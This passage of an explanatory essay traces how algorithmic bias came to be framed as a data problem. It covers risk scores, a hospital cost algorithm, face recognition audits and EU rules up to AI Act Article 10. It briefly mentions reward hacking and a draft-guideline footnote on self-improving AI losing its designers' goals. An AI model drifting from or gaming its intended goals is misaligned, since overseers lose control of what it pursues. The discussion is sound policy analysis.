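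In practice the restriction is less firm than it sounds, because judges may still use a score as one factor in deciding whether someone can live safely in the community. In many cases that means choosing between probation and prison. Loomis's judge had named the risk assessment as a reason for refusing probation. The justices upheld the sentence largely because the judge later said it would have been the same without COMPAS, a claim an appeal court would find hard to check.

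### A hospital score that predicted cost

A false positive matters less when a high score brings help instead of punishment. American hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complicated health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used scores. Unlike ProPublica, they could see the software's inputs, what it was trained to predict and what later happened to patients.

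The study's main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Black patients had to be sicker to qualify, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions at the 97th percentile, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

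The score did not use race. Its designers wanted to find patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost the following year. It did this about equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested several reasons, including poverty, difficulty reaching a clinic, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, an accurate forecast of spending underestimates Black patients' needs.

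To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a programme without this disparity. They repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised Black patients' share of the automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then tested a practical remedy by training three new models that differed only in their target variable. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. These shares are much lower than the simulation's 46.5%, partly because the simulation sorted patients by illnesses that had already appeared, which a real model would have to forecast. Changing the target made little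 difference to how well the models worked. The patients rated highest by the chronic-conditions model accounted for more of the illness than those rated highest by the cost model, and for 12.1% of all costs compared with 16.5%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed the target to a combination of health and cost, keeping the same sample, inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

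The main problem was therefore a wrongly specified objective. The model did the task its designers set, and more complete spending records would only have made it predict costs more accurately. The problem resembles reward hacking, though this model simply forecast costs, as it was trained to do. Such an error need not affect only one race. A poor white patient who lives far from a clinic may also be sick but have low medical costs, and would lose out for the same reason, but a comparison between Black and white patients would not show this.

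Obermeyer and colleagues accurately described the result as racial bias. They described the remedy as changing "the data we feed the algorithm", by which they meant the labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns to predict. This was a data problem in that broad sense, but a hospital that responded to "biased data" by adding records of more Black patients would have missed the cause.

Whether cost was the wrong target also depends on the programme's purpose. It was a mistake if the purpose was to help the sickest people. If the purpose was to save money, the manufacturer predicted roughly the right thing, and the objection is to letting savings decide who gets care. Hospitals had a reason to predict which patients would be expensive, because their contracts made them bear some of the financial risk. Obermeyer and colleagues accepted that cost was partly a reasonable choice, but pointed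 out that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce spending overall.

Doctors corrected only a little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the sickest people within each band of scores. The Wisconsin justices had relied on judges to notice when a score did not fit the defendant. Judges may do better than doctors, but these figures are a reason not to assume so.

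### New York's response

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software as Impact Pro. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* quotes their demand that the company show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported that the state had opened an investigation and that the regulators had called the discriminatory results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not".

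The regulators identified the cause correctly, objecting to the use of "historic spending" to decide who needed care rather than asking for a more representative sample. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost", as the company had intended. It added that Impact Pro also used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in people's care. The first point was true but did not answer the complaint, since the accuracy of the cost forecast was never in doubt. The regulators left the company to decide how to prove that the software was fair, and a test against later spending would have made it look fair.

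The same financial regulator later issued more general rules, adopting Insurance Circular Letter 7 on 11 July 2024. The letter sets out what the regulator expects of insurers that use AI or outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing (Gaul and Potesky, 2024, *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance*). According to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, insurers must assess such systems before using them and look for a less biased alternative if one group does disproportionately badly. They are also responsible for biased decisions that result from tools they buy.

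A duty to look for alternatives would have suited Impact Pro well, because changing the target removed most of the disparity without new inputs or a new method. But the letter covers what insurers charge and whom they insure, not how patients are selected for extra nursing. Even within insurance, a test's result depends on which people the insurer compares. The letter forbids unfair discrimination between "similarly situated individuals", which could mean people with the same illnesses or people with the same expected costs. Impact Pro treated Black and white patients with the same expected costs about equally, but treated those with the same illnesses very unequally.

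## Face analysis and the dispute over where bias comes from

Face analysis software fits the data framing better than either risk score does. Developers train it on large collections of photos, and it tends to make more mistakes about groups that rarely appear in them. The target variable is also less open to dispute than future arrests or medical costs, because two photos either show the same person or they don't.

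### Gender Shades and the retest

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. They first examined existing benchmarks, the standard sets of examples used to compare programs. They sorted the faces with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin into six types, and counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". In one US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were women with darker skin, so a program could mislabel all of those women and still score above 95%.

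Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced benchmark from official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. The table shows the share of each group that each program mislabelled.

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
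| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

All three companies' programs had an overall accuracy of about 88% or more. But darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the benchmark, accounted for more than 60% of each program's mistakes.

Photo quality could have explained the gap, because the European pictures tended to have higher resolution. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African photos, which were consistent and showed many people of both skin types. The gap remained, with Microsoft's program mislabelling 23.8% of the darker women there and nobody else.

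Unbalanced training data were a likely cause, but the study could not confirm this because none of the companies described its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that skin colour was not the whole explanation, and that the training photos may also have lacked certain facial shapes and ways of displaying gender. The programs' design also mattered, because they used a cut-off to turn a score into a label and customers could not adjust it. Face++ mislabelled very few darker men and a third of darker women, so a different cut-off would probably have labelled more of the women correctly but also mislabelled more of the men.

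In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on updated versions of the programs in August 2018. The error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The contrast suggests public criticism spurred the improvements, though nobody had measured earlier versions of the Amazon and Kairos programs. A 2026 report by the Federation of American Scientists, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, attributes Microsoft's improvement to balancing its datasets. That improvement is probably the clearest success of treating bias as a data problem.

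### NIST's tests of face recognition

Labelling a face as male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested face recognition for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Their report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, noted that critics of face recognition often cited research that had not tested it.

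A face recognition program converts each photo into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the program reports a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. One-to-one matching checks a claimed identity, as when a traveller shows a passport. One-to-many matching searches a database, or gallery, for anyone who resembles the person in a photo.

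Grother and his colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, taken from American visa, immigration, border and police records. False negative rates usually differed between groups by less than a factor of three, but false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In good-quality immigration photos, false positives were most common for African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans.

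Some algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, reversing part of this pattern. According to NIST's summary, Grother called the result "an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes", but stressed that the study had not investigated causes.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, judged the best products more favourably in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020). It pointed out that at least six of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms had more false positives for Black men than for white men at one threshold, but fewer at another. NIST had also found highly accurate one-to-many algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives. Both accounts are correct, because most algorithms had a gap but some of the best did not. A city considering face recognition would need to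 know which algorithm its police would use, and at what threshold.

The Federation of American Scientists used NIST's March 2025 test results to compare the ten most accurate one-to-one algorithms. On average, their false positive rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. The top algorithm's false positive rate was about one in 50 for West African women over 65 and one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. These ratios are uncertain because narrow groups have fewer photos and a visa photo filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, put the difference between racial groups in practice at a factor of about 1.5.

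NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, covers one-to-many searches. Its examples include false positive rates about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as for Eastern European women. The gallery had about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which creates more chances for a false match but explains only a small part of the difference. It had fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women, so their numbers in the gallery do not explain their higher rate.

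In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps persisted in the latest one-to-one results. According to the Federation of American Scientists, some companies sharply reduced the ratio between groups within two or three years, while at others it grew.

A large ratio between two groups' error rates may matter little if errors are rare enough. Few people would object to a phone that wrongly unlocked for one stranger in a billion from one group and two in a billion from another. The best one-to-one error rate fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025, but this accuracy depends on good photos. When the best algorithm for matching mugshots was used to match kiosk pictures with visa photos, its rate of missed matches rose from about one in 500 to one in 30, and images from security cameras are often worse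 than kiosk pictures.

### Gathering more faces

Companies sought more varied training data to close a real gap, but some collected it in ways that burdened the people they meant to help. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million Flickr photos meant to make face analysis fairer. Two months later NBC News reported that IBM had not asked the people in the photos for permission. That October the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors for Google had offered $5 gift cards for face scans and had sought out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta. Google suspended the project.

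A dataset can also be unbalanced when it has the same number of faces from each group. The Federation of American Scientists describes BUPT-Balancedface, a dataset with equal numbers of African, Asian, Indian and Caucasian faces. Researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures. The dataset's makers also had to decide what counted as one group, such as whether to treat "Asian" as one category or several.

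Some experiments with balanced data have still produced unequal accuracy, and a few with less balanced data have produced more equal results. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in training data as one possible cause of false positives, but attributes many false negatives to photography. For example, a camera operator may underexpose dark skin or fail to adjust the camera for a very tall person.

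### The PULSE dispute

In June 2020 a public argument began over the causes of bias. Researchers at Duke University had built PULSE, a tool that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. It searches the faces that another model can generate for one that would match the blurred picture when shrunk. Many different faces could match, so PULSE cannot recover the original. A Twitter user gave it a blurred picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man's face. VentureBeat reported that it also turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave Asian women white features.

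Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded, "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." He said the developers had trained the model on a collection of mainly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru, by then a leader of Google's AI ethics team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias," and recommended a tutorial she had given on the subject.

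LeCun was probably right about what would happen if PULSE were trained on pictures from Senegal, but that version would presumably make white people look African, so it would still fail people who were rare in the data. The Gradient, an online magazine that collected the exchange, also quoted El Mahdi El Mhamdi's objection that the results depend on what a system is trained to minimise. He argued that a system trained on the entire American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised the average error, but might make more people look Black if it minimised the median error. LeCun recommended showing a model each category equally often during training. Alex Rubinsteyn, another participant, replied that this was also an algorithmic choice.

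LeCun then wrote a 17-part thread explaining that he had not meant that data was the only cause of bias. He listed five causes: the data, the features designers select from it, the model's architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the model. He maintained that PULSE's bias came from its data. More generally, he argued that data had become the main source of bias because modern models learn features from raw pictures, whereas engineers used to design those features by hand. This change is a good reason to examine the data early, but it does not apply to the objective or deployment, which he had also listed.

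LeCun's advice to discuss the matter unemotionally caused a second quarrel, because many researchers thought he was lecturing a Black woman on her own subject. A Facebook vice-president apologised for how the conversation had escalated. Earlier that month Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, had made a point similar to the shorter version of LeCun's claim, telling VentureBeat that AI bias is generally the result of biased data.

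### How design can worsen bias in the same data

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, set out the opposing case in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). As *Bias in the Machine* summarises her argument, fixing bias through data requires developers to know in advance which sensitive traits will lead to harm and to have complete, reliable labels for those traits, and they rarely have either. Someone assembling millions of faces from the internet does not know each person's race, and may not think to check for age or disability. Even with perfect labels, a model may use other features as proxies for these traits.

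If the data will always be imperfect, Hooker reasoned, the harm depends on both the data and what the model does with them. Engineers usually choose designs that give high overall accuracy. Two designs with the same overall accuracy can have very different error rates for a rare group, so a choice that looks neutral may not be. She gave several examples in which the training data stay the same:

- **Compression:** Engineers shrink a model so that it can run on a phone, often by deleting the connections that contribute least to its overall accuracy. Some of those connections may matter only for unusual faces. Hooker and her colleagues found that compressed image models kept nearly all their overall accuracy but made many more mistakes on rare kinds of examples.
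- **Length of training:** Models tend to learn common patterns first and rare ones later. An engineer who stops when the average has nearly levelled off may stop before the model has learned the rare ones.
- **Differential privacy:** This technique makes it hard to tell whether a particular person's data were in the training set. It limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise. A rare group has few examples, and each may need to change the model a lot, so the model loses more of what it would have learned about that group. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that the technique widened the gap between Black and white faces in a program that labelled people's sex.

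As with Amazon's hiring tool, ordinary testing may miss such damage, because mistakes about a small group barely lower the overall score. An engineer might accept that slight drop to get a much smaller model.

In all three cases, the group suffers because it is rare, and more examples would protect it, as a defender of the data framing could point out. Data and design therefore interact. But developers cannot make every group common, because there are too many possible groups, including some they will not have thought of. Hooker concluded that changing a model's design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. She also worried that blaming the data lets model designers avoid responsibility for their choices.

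### Fixing software and questioning its purpose

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of both Kleinberg's proof and the hospital study, was more hopeful. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, published in the *New York Times* in December 2019, he compared two of his own studies. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers invented résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew about 50% more calls for interview than those with Black-sounding names. The experiment took a great deal of work and did not show how to change the managers' behaviour. In the hospital study, the researchers found the bias by analysing records and then helped the manufacturer reduce it.

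People recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that human reviewers often fail to catch face recognition software's errors. The software is easier to correct than police officers' judgement, because a company can release a fixed version to all its customers.

However, Mullainathan's argument depends on outsiders being able to inspect the software, and companies often keep their formulas or training data secret. The hospital repair also changed the target variable, so although it is good evidence that developers can correct biased software, it is weaker evidence that they should do so by adding data.

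Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum had made a more basic objection a year earlier in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They argued that treating bias as a technical problem occupies researchers and makes companies look responsible, while drawing attention away from whether a system should exist. They added that trying to solve the problem gives companies a reason to collect more data about people, and that success may make matters worse if it helps the authorities watch minority groups. The IBM and Google projects soon confirmed the point about data collection. It is harder to establish whether work on bias diverted attention, and the history of police face recognition offers evidence on both sides.

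### Police use, bans and moratoria

Some police searches have no similarity threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, whether or not the suspect is in the gallery, and the result depends on how a person chooses among them. Grother and his colleagues pointed out that differences in false positive rates don't matter in these searches, because every search for someone outside the gallery produces false candidates.

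By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken face recognition matches. Most of those arrested were Black. Police arrested Robert Williams for theft after software matched him to a dark, blurry image from a shop camera. They had shown the video to an employee of the shop's insurance company, who picked Williams out of a set of photos, and they did not investigate his alibi. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after officers steered a victim towards identifying him. A more accurate algorithm might have matched different people, but it would not have improved how police investigated the cases.

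Customers can also choose a poor confidence threshold. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's software at its default threshold of 80%, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots, and a disproportionate number of them were people of color. Amazon replied that it recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU answered that setting a dangerous default and giving customers little guidance was itself a problem.

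In May 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using face recognition. Boston followed in June 2020, and that September Portland, Oregon, banned its use by city agencies and by private businesses in public places. San Francisco's ordinance cited racial injustice and the threat of constant government monitoring, which would be a concern even if the technology were perfectly accurate.

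Companies also acted in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM left the general face recognition business, Amazon stopped police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until there was a national law. VentureBeat gave Buolamwini and Gebru's work much of the credit for these decisions, and named it as one reason members of Congress wanted to ban federal use. Here, research on unequal error rates helped people who wanted to stop the technology altogether, which counts against the idea that work on bias always diverts attention from whether the technology should be used at all.

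Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021, but other companies continued to supply the police. The Federation of American Scientists reports that about 10% of American police departments use face recognition and that Clearview is among the most widely used suppliers. Clearview says it has collected more than 70 billion face images from the internet. The federation still lists the bans in San Francisco, Boston and Portland, along with a proposed federal moratorium. Several states restrict police use instead of banning it. Maryland limits it to certain serious crimes, and Montana and Utah require warrants. The European Union also regulates biometric identification.

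Virginia's laws offer better support for Powles and Nissenbaum. In 2021 the state barred local police from using face recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. A 2022 law let them use an algorithm that had found at least 98% of true matches in a NIST test and whose performance varied little by race, skin tone, ethnicity or sex. Legislators had made equal accuracy a condition for using a technology they had barred a year earlier, though they also limited the purposes for which police could use it.

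## How the European Union came to regulate training data

In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a law on robots that act on their own and on who should pay for the damage they cause. In 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act, which had an article on training data. The proposal addressed the earlier concern about autonomy in a separate article requiring human oversight.

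### Robots as "electronic persons"

The European Parliament cannot propose legislation itself, so in its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) it asked the Commission to do so. It defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to "take decisions and implement them in the outside world" without external control. It reasoned that existing law makes manufacturers, owners and users liable for harm they could have foreseen and avoided, but a robot that learns from its own experience may do something nobody foresaw. The victim could use the EU's 1985 product liability rules, but would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

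Members wanted people to have control over intelligent machines "at all times". They asked the Commission to consider a register of advanced robots and a European agency with its own technical experts, and wanted such robots to carry a "black box" that records the logic behind each decision. They also accepted that AI might eventually surpass human intellect, and called for research into long-term risks. The recitals, which open the text and give its reasons, mention discrimination once, as one of several challenges that machine learning raises.

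The best-known option for the Commission to study was that, in the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. Companies already have this sort of legal personality, which lets them own property and owe money. Other options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be 'electronic persons'* reported that the Parliament's legal affairs committee had easily passed the draft, which came from Mady Delvaux-Stehres, a socialist member from Luxembourg.

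The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, rejected legal personality for robots in May 2017. It saw a moral hazard, since manufacturers would have less reason to build safe robots if the robots carried the liability. In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics wrote to the Commission that the proposal for electronic personality was based on an overestimate of what even the most advanced robots could do. A robot also has no money to pay victims unless somebody provides it, and an insurer or a fund can pay them without the robot being a legal person. The Commission never proposed the status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

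This part of the 2017 programme failed because of these objections, which did not concern bias or training data. Work on liability continued separately. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A 2024 revision of the product liability rules expressly extended them to software.

### An existing law on automated decisions

The EU already had rules for computers that make decisions about people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A 1995 directive contained a similar right. The GDPR right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain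 human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it applies to a bank whose software refuses loans by itself but not to an employer whose recruiters look at a ranking and then decide for themselves, as Amazon's reportedly did. The data protection authorities tried to close this loophole by advising that a token signature does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

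The GDPR does less to regulate data quality than its name might suggest. Its accuracy principle concerns whether each person's record is correct, so a dataset with accurate records of only men would satisfy it. A recital urges organisations to use suitable statistical procedures and prevent discriminatory effects, but recitals do not create duties by themselves. The regulation also restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data about ethnic origin and health. This protects people but makes bias harder to measure, because a company cannot compare its error rates for two ethnic groups without knowing or guessing who belongs to each.

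By 2018, every member state had a data protection authority, companies had data protection staff, and lawyers had a settled idea of human intervention. Nothing comparable existed for autonomous robots. This probably made it easier to think about AI in terms of data, although the AI Act later took most of its mechanisms from product safety law.

### The expert group's draft

In June 2018 the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) to write voluntary ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations. Smuha, who had coordinated the group, explained in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the Commission wanted guidance developers could apply, since many governments and organisations had already published abstract principles. The group's 52 members included employees of Google, IBM, Airbus and SAP,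 along with academics, trade unionists and consumer advocates. Another member was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on the risks of advanced AI.

The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, calls the collection and selection of training data a "predominant way to inject bias" in its glossary. Under "Data Governance", it states that datasets inevitably contain biases and that "one has to be able to prune these away before engaging in training". These passages treat bias almost entirely as a data problem.

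In the same passage, the group conceded that records of human behaviour contain misjudgements and errors, but expected large datasets to dilute them because correct actions usually outnumber mistakes. That reasoning holds for random slips, which roughly cancel out, but not for a prejudice shared by most of the people whose behaviour was recorded, as in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example.

Elsewhere the draft is much broader. Under its section on testing, developers should test the behaviour of the whole system as well as the data. Under one of its ten requirements, "Governance of AI Autonomy", systems with more autonomy need more testing and stricter governance. In a footnote, the AI HLEG sorts autonomy into five levels, from programs that only respond to a stimulus to machines that would have to understand rules and conventions. At the fourth level, a system can plan its own actions once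 somebody has given it goals. The checklist at the end includes a question about whether self-learning and autonomous systems have a "stop button".

Section 5.5 covered longer-term concerns, and the group warned that it had been "highly controversial" among the members. It gave three examples: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them), and general AI that improves itself without supervision. Members who favoured the section argued that even if such developments were very unlikely, some could do very great damage, so risk assessments should include them and research to reduce the uncertainty should be funded. A footnote describes how self-improving AI could lose the goals its designers carefully gave it as each system builds a more powerful successor, a risk that better training data for the first system would not rule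 out.

### From draft to final text

More than 500 people commented on the draft during a six-week consultation, and the group published the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. According to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, they kept many of the draft's core elements in a more streamlined form. The changes that bear on data and autonomy are these:

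| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requirements | Ten | Seven |
| Autonomy of systems | A requirement of its own, "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)" | Part of "Human agency and oversight", together with people's own freedom to decide |
| When governance should be stricter | The more autonomy a system has | The less oversight people can exercise over it |
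| Stop button | In the checklist | Still in the checklist |
| Where bias comes from | Glossary stresses training data | Glossary lists data, hand-written rules and what a system learns during use |
| What to do about bias | Prune it from the data, or correct for it in training | Remove it during collection where possible, and examine the system's purpose and design |
| Longer-term concerns | Three examples in the main text, each with an explanatory footnote | A short paragraph without examples, and a footnote that lists some and adds that many people find them unrealistic |

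Section 5.5 therefore became shorter. The final paragraph still recommends regular assessments of long-term concerns, but the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its designers' goals is gone. That was the only passage from which a developer could learn what the danger was. The whole list of critical concerns also moved from the first chapter, on ethical purpose, to a set of examples at the end.

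Smuha called the question of whether to include general AI and artificial moral agents the "most blatant" case of irreconcilable opinions. Commenters disagreed about whether they were realistic enough to include, and the members had split in the same way. Smuha does not report anyone arguing that the guidelines should leave such systems out to make room for discussing discrimination. Some people also found the draft too negative about AI, while others found it too optimistic.

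The change to the autonomy requirement is subtler. The draft tied the strictness of governance to a system's autonomy, so a fully automatic trading program would need strict governance however many people watched it. The final wording tied it to human oversight, so the program's owner could reduce the need for strict governance by assigning people to watch. That is sensible if those people can intervene, but it also rewards owners who appoint supervisors in name only. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists three forms of oversight. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision, a human "on the loop" monitors the system as it runs, and a human "in command" decides whether and when to use it at all.

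The final text moved away from treating bias as a data problem. It recognized that a system's purpose and design can themselves be unfair, an approach that would have covered the cost-based hospital score much better than a rule about removing data.

### The missing red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, published a hostile account of the drafting in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day the final guidelines appeared. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the retailer Zalando, were responsible for drawing up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and the use of AI that people can no longer understand or control.

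Metzinger wrote that the chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, gently asked whether the group could remove the word "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, along with members who wanted a positive vision, then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". Some of the prohibitions disappeared and the rest became "critical concerns". Metzinger called the result "ethics washing", meaning that companies use ethical debate to delay binding law. He also thought the guidelines were the best of their kind in the world.

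This is the recollection of one member, Metzinger, who had lost the argument. The December draft is consistent with his account in one respect, since it already uses the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" and says that members had not agreed about them. If he is right, the prohibitions were dropped because companies disliked bans. The data framing may have been convenient for those companies, since a promise to improve datasets costs less than giving up a product, but Metzinger did not say that anyone offered such a promise in exchange for dropping the prohibitions.

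In June 2019 the group's second report recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act proposal of 2021 prohibited social scoring by public authorities. The proposal did not adopt the other two red lines that Metzinger named, since it exempted military systems and did not ban AI that people cannot control.

### Six requirements in the White Paper

Ursula von der Leyen, who became president of the Commission in December 2019, had promised legislation on AI within her first 100 days. What came in February 2020 was a White Paper, a document that sets out ideas for a law and invites comments. For high-risk AI it proposed requirements under six headings:

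- training data
- the keeping of data and records
- information for users and authorities
- robustness and accuracy
- human oversight
- specific rules for certain uses, such as remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance from their faces or other physical traits

The first two of the White Paper's six headings concern data directly. The expert group had made "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" a separate requirement, but the White Paper dropped that heading and dealt with discrimination mainly under training data. It suggested datasets broad enough to represent people of different sexes and ethnic origins. A reader of the six headings would conclude that a company prevents discrimination by choosing its training examples well.

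In a passage that Balayn and Gürses quote, the Commission traced breaches of fundamental rights either to "flaws in the overall design of AI systems", including poor human oversight, or to the use of data without correcting possible bias. For safety, it also wanted training data to cover the dangerous situations a system might encounter. The American science council had recommended sharing data on automated vehicles for the same reason in 2016.

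### What Article 10 asks for

On 21 April 2021, the Commission proposed the AI Act, which sorted AI by use. The proposal banned a few uses, placed no new duties on many, and classed those in between as high-risk, including software for hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, policing and border control. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, had to meet seven sets of requirements before selling it, including the data requirements in Article 10.

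The most quoted sentence of Article 10 in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Developers use validation data to choose between versions of a model, and testing data to check the version they have chosen. No large dataset could literally meet the requirement. Someone who labels a million photos will mislabel some, and no collection of job applications is complete. The Commission seems to have known this, because in the recital explaining the article (quoted in Balayn and Gürses) it asked only that the data be "sufficiently" relevant and suited to the system's intended purpose.

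The final text, which became law in 2024, made the article possible to follow. It requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. But somebody now has to decide what is sufficient. A company that sells hiring software in Portugal and Finland might reasonably say that its data represent applicants in the two countries together, while an older applicant in Finland might reasonably object that the data don't sufficiently represent older Finnish applicants.

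Other parts of Article 10 get less attention and may matter more. Providers must manage how they make design choices, collect and label data, and look for gaps and possible biases. They must also formulate their assumptions about what the data are supposed to "measure and represent". That clause covers the target variable. Had it applied to the hospital score, the manufacturer would have had to write down that it was using medical costs to represent medical need, and a regulator could have asked whether the two were the same. The clause does not require the company to choose a better target. The final text adds a requirement that providers prevent and reduce the biases they find, especially in systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as when arrest records guide police patrols.

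Article 10 would have helped less with COMPAS, because better records would not have removed the conflict between measures of fairness. The article does not specify which measure a provider must satisfy when two conflict.

It also deals with the obstacle that the GDPR had created. Providers may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. The final text allows this only if, among other conditions, other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and the provider deletes the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. Balayn and Gürses had asked for hard limits of this kind because a right to collect such data in the name of fairness could increase surveillance of minorities. Google's effort to collect images of darker-skinned faces had already shown how that can happen.

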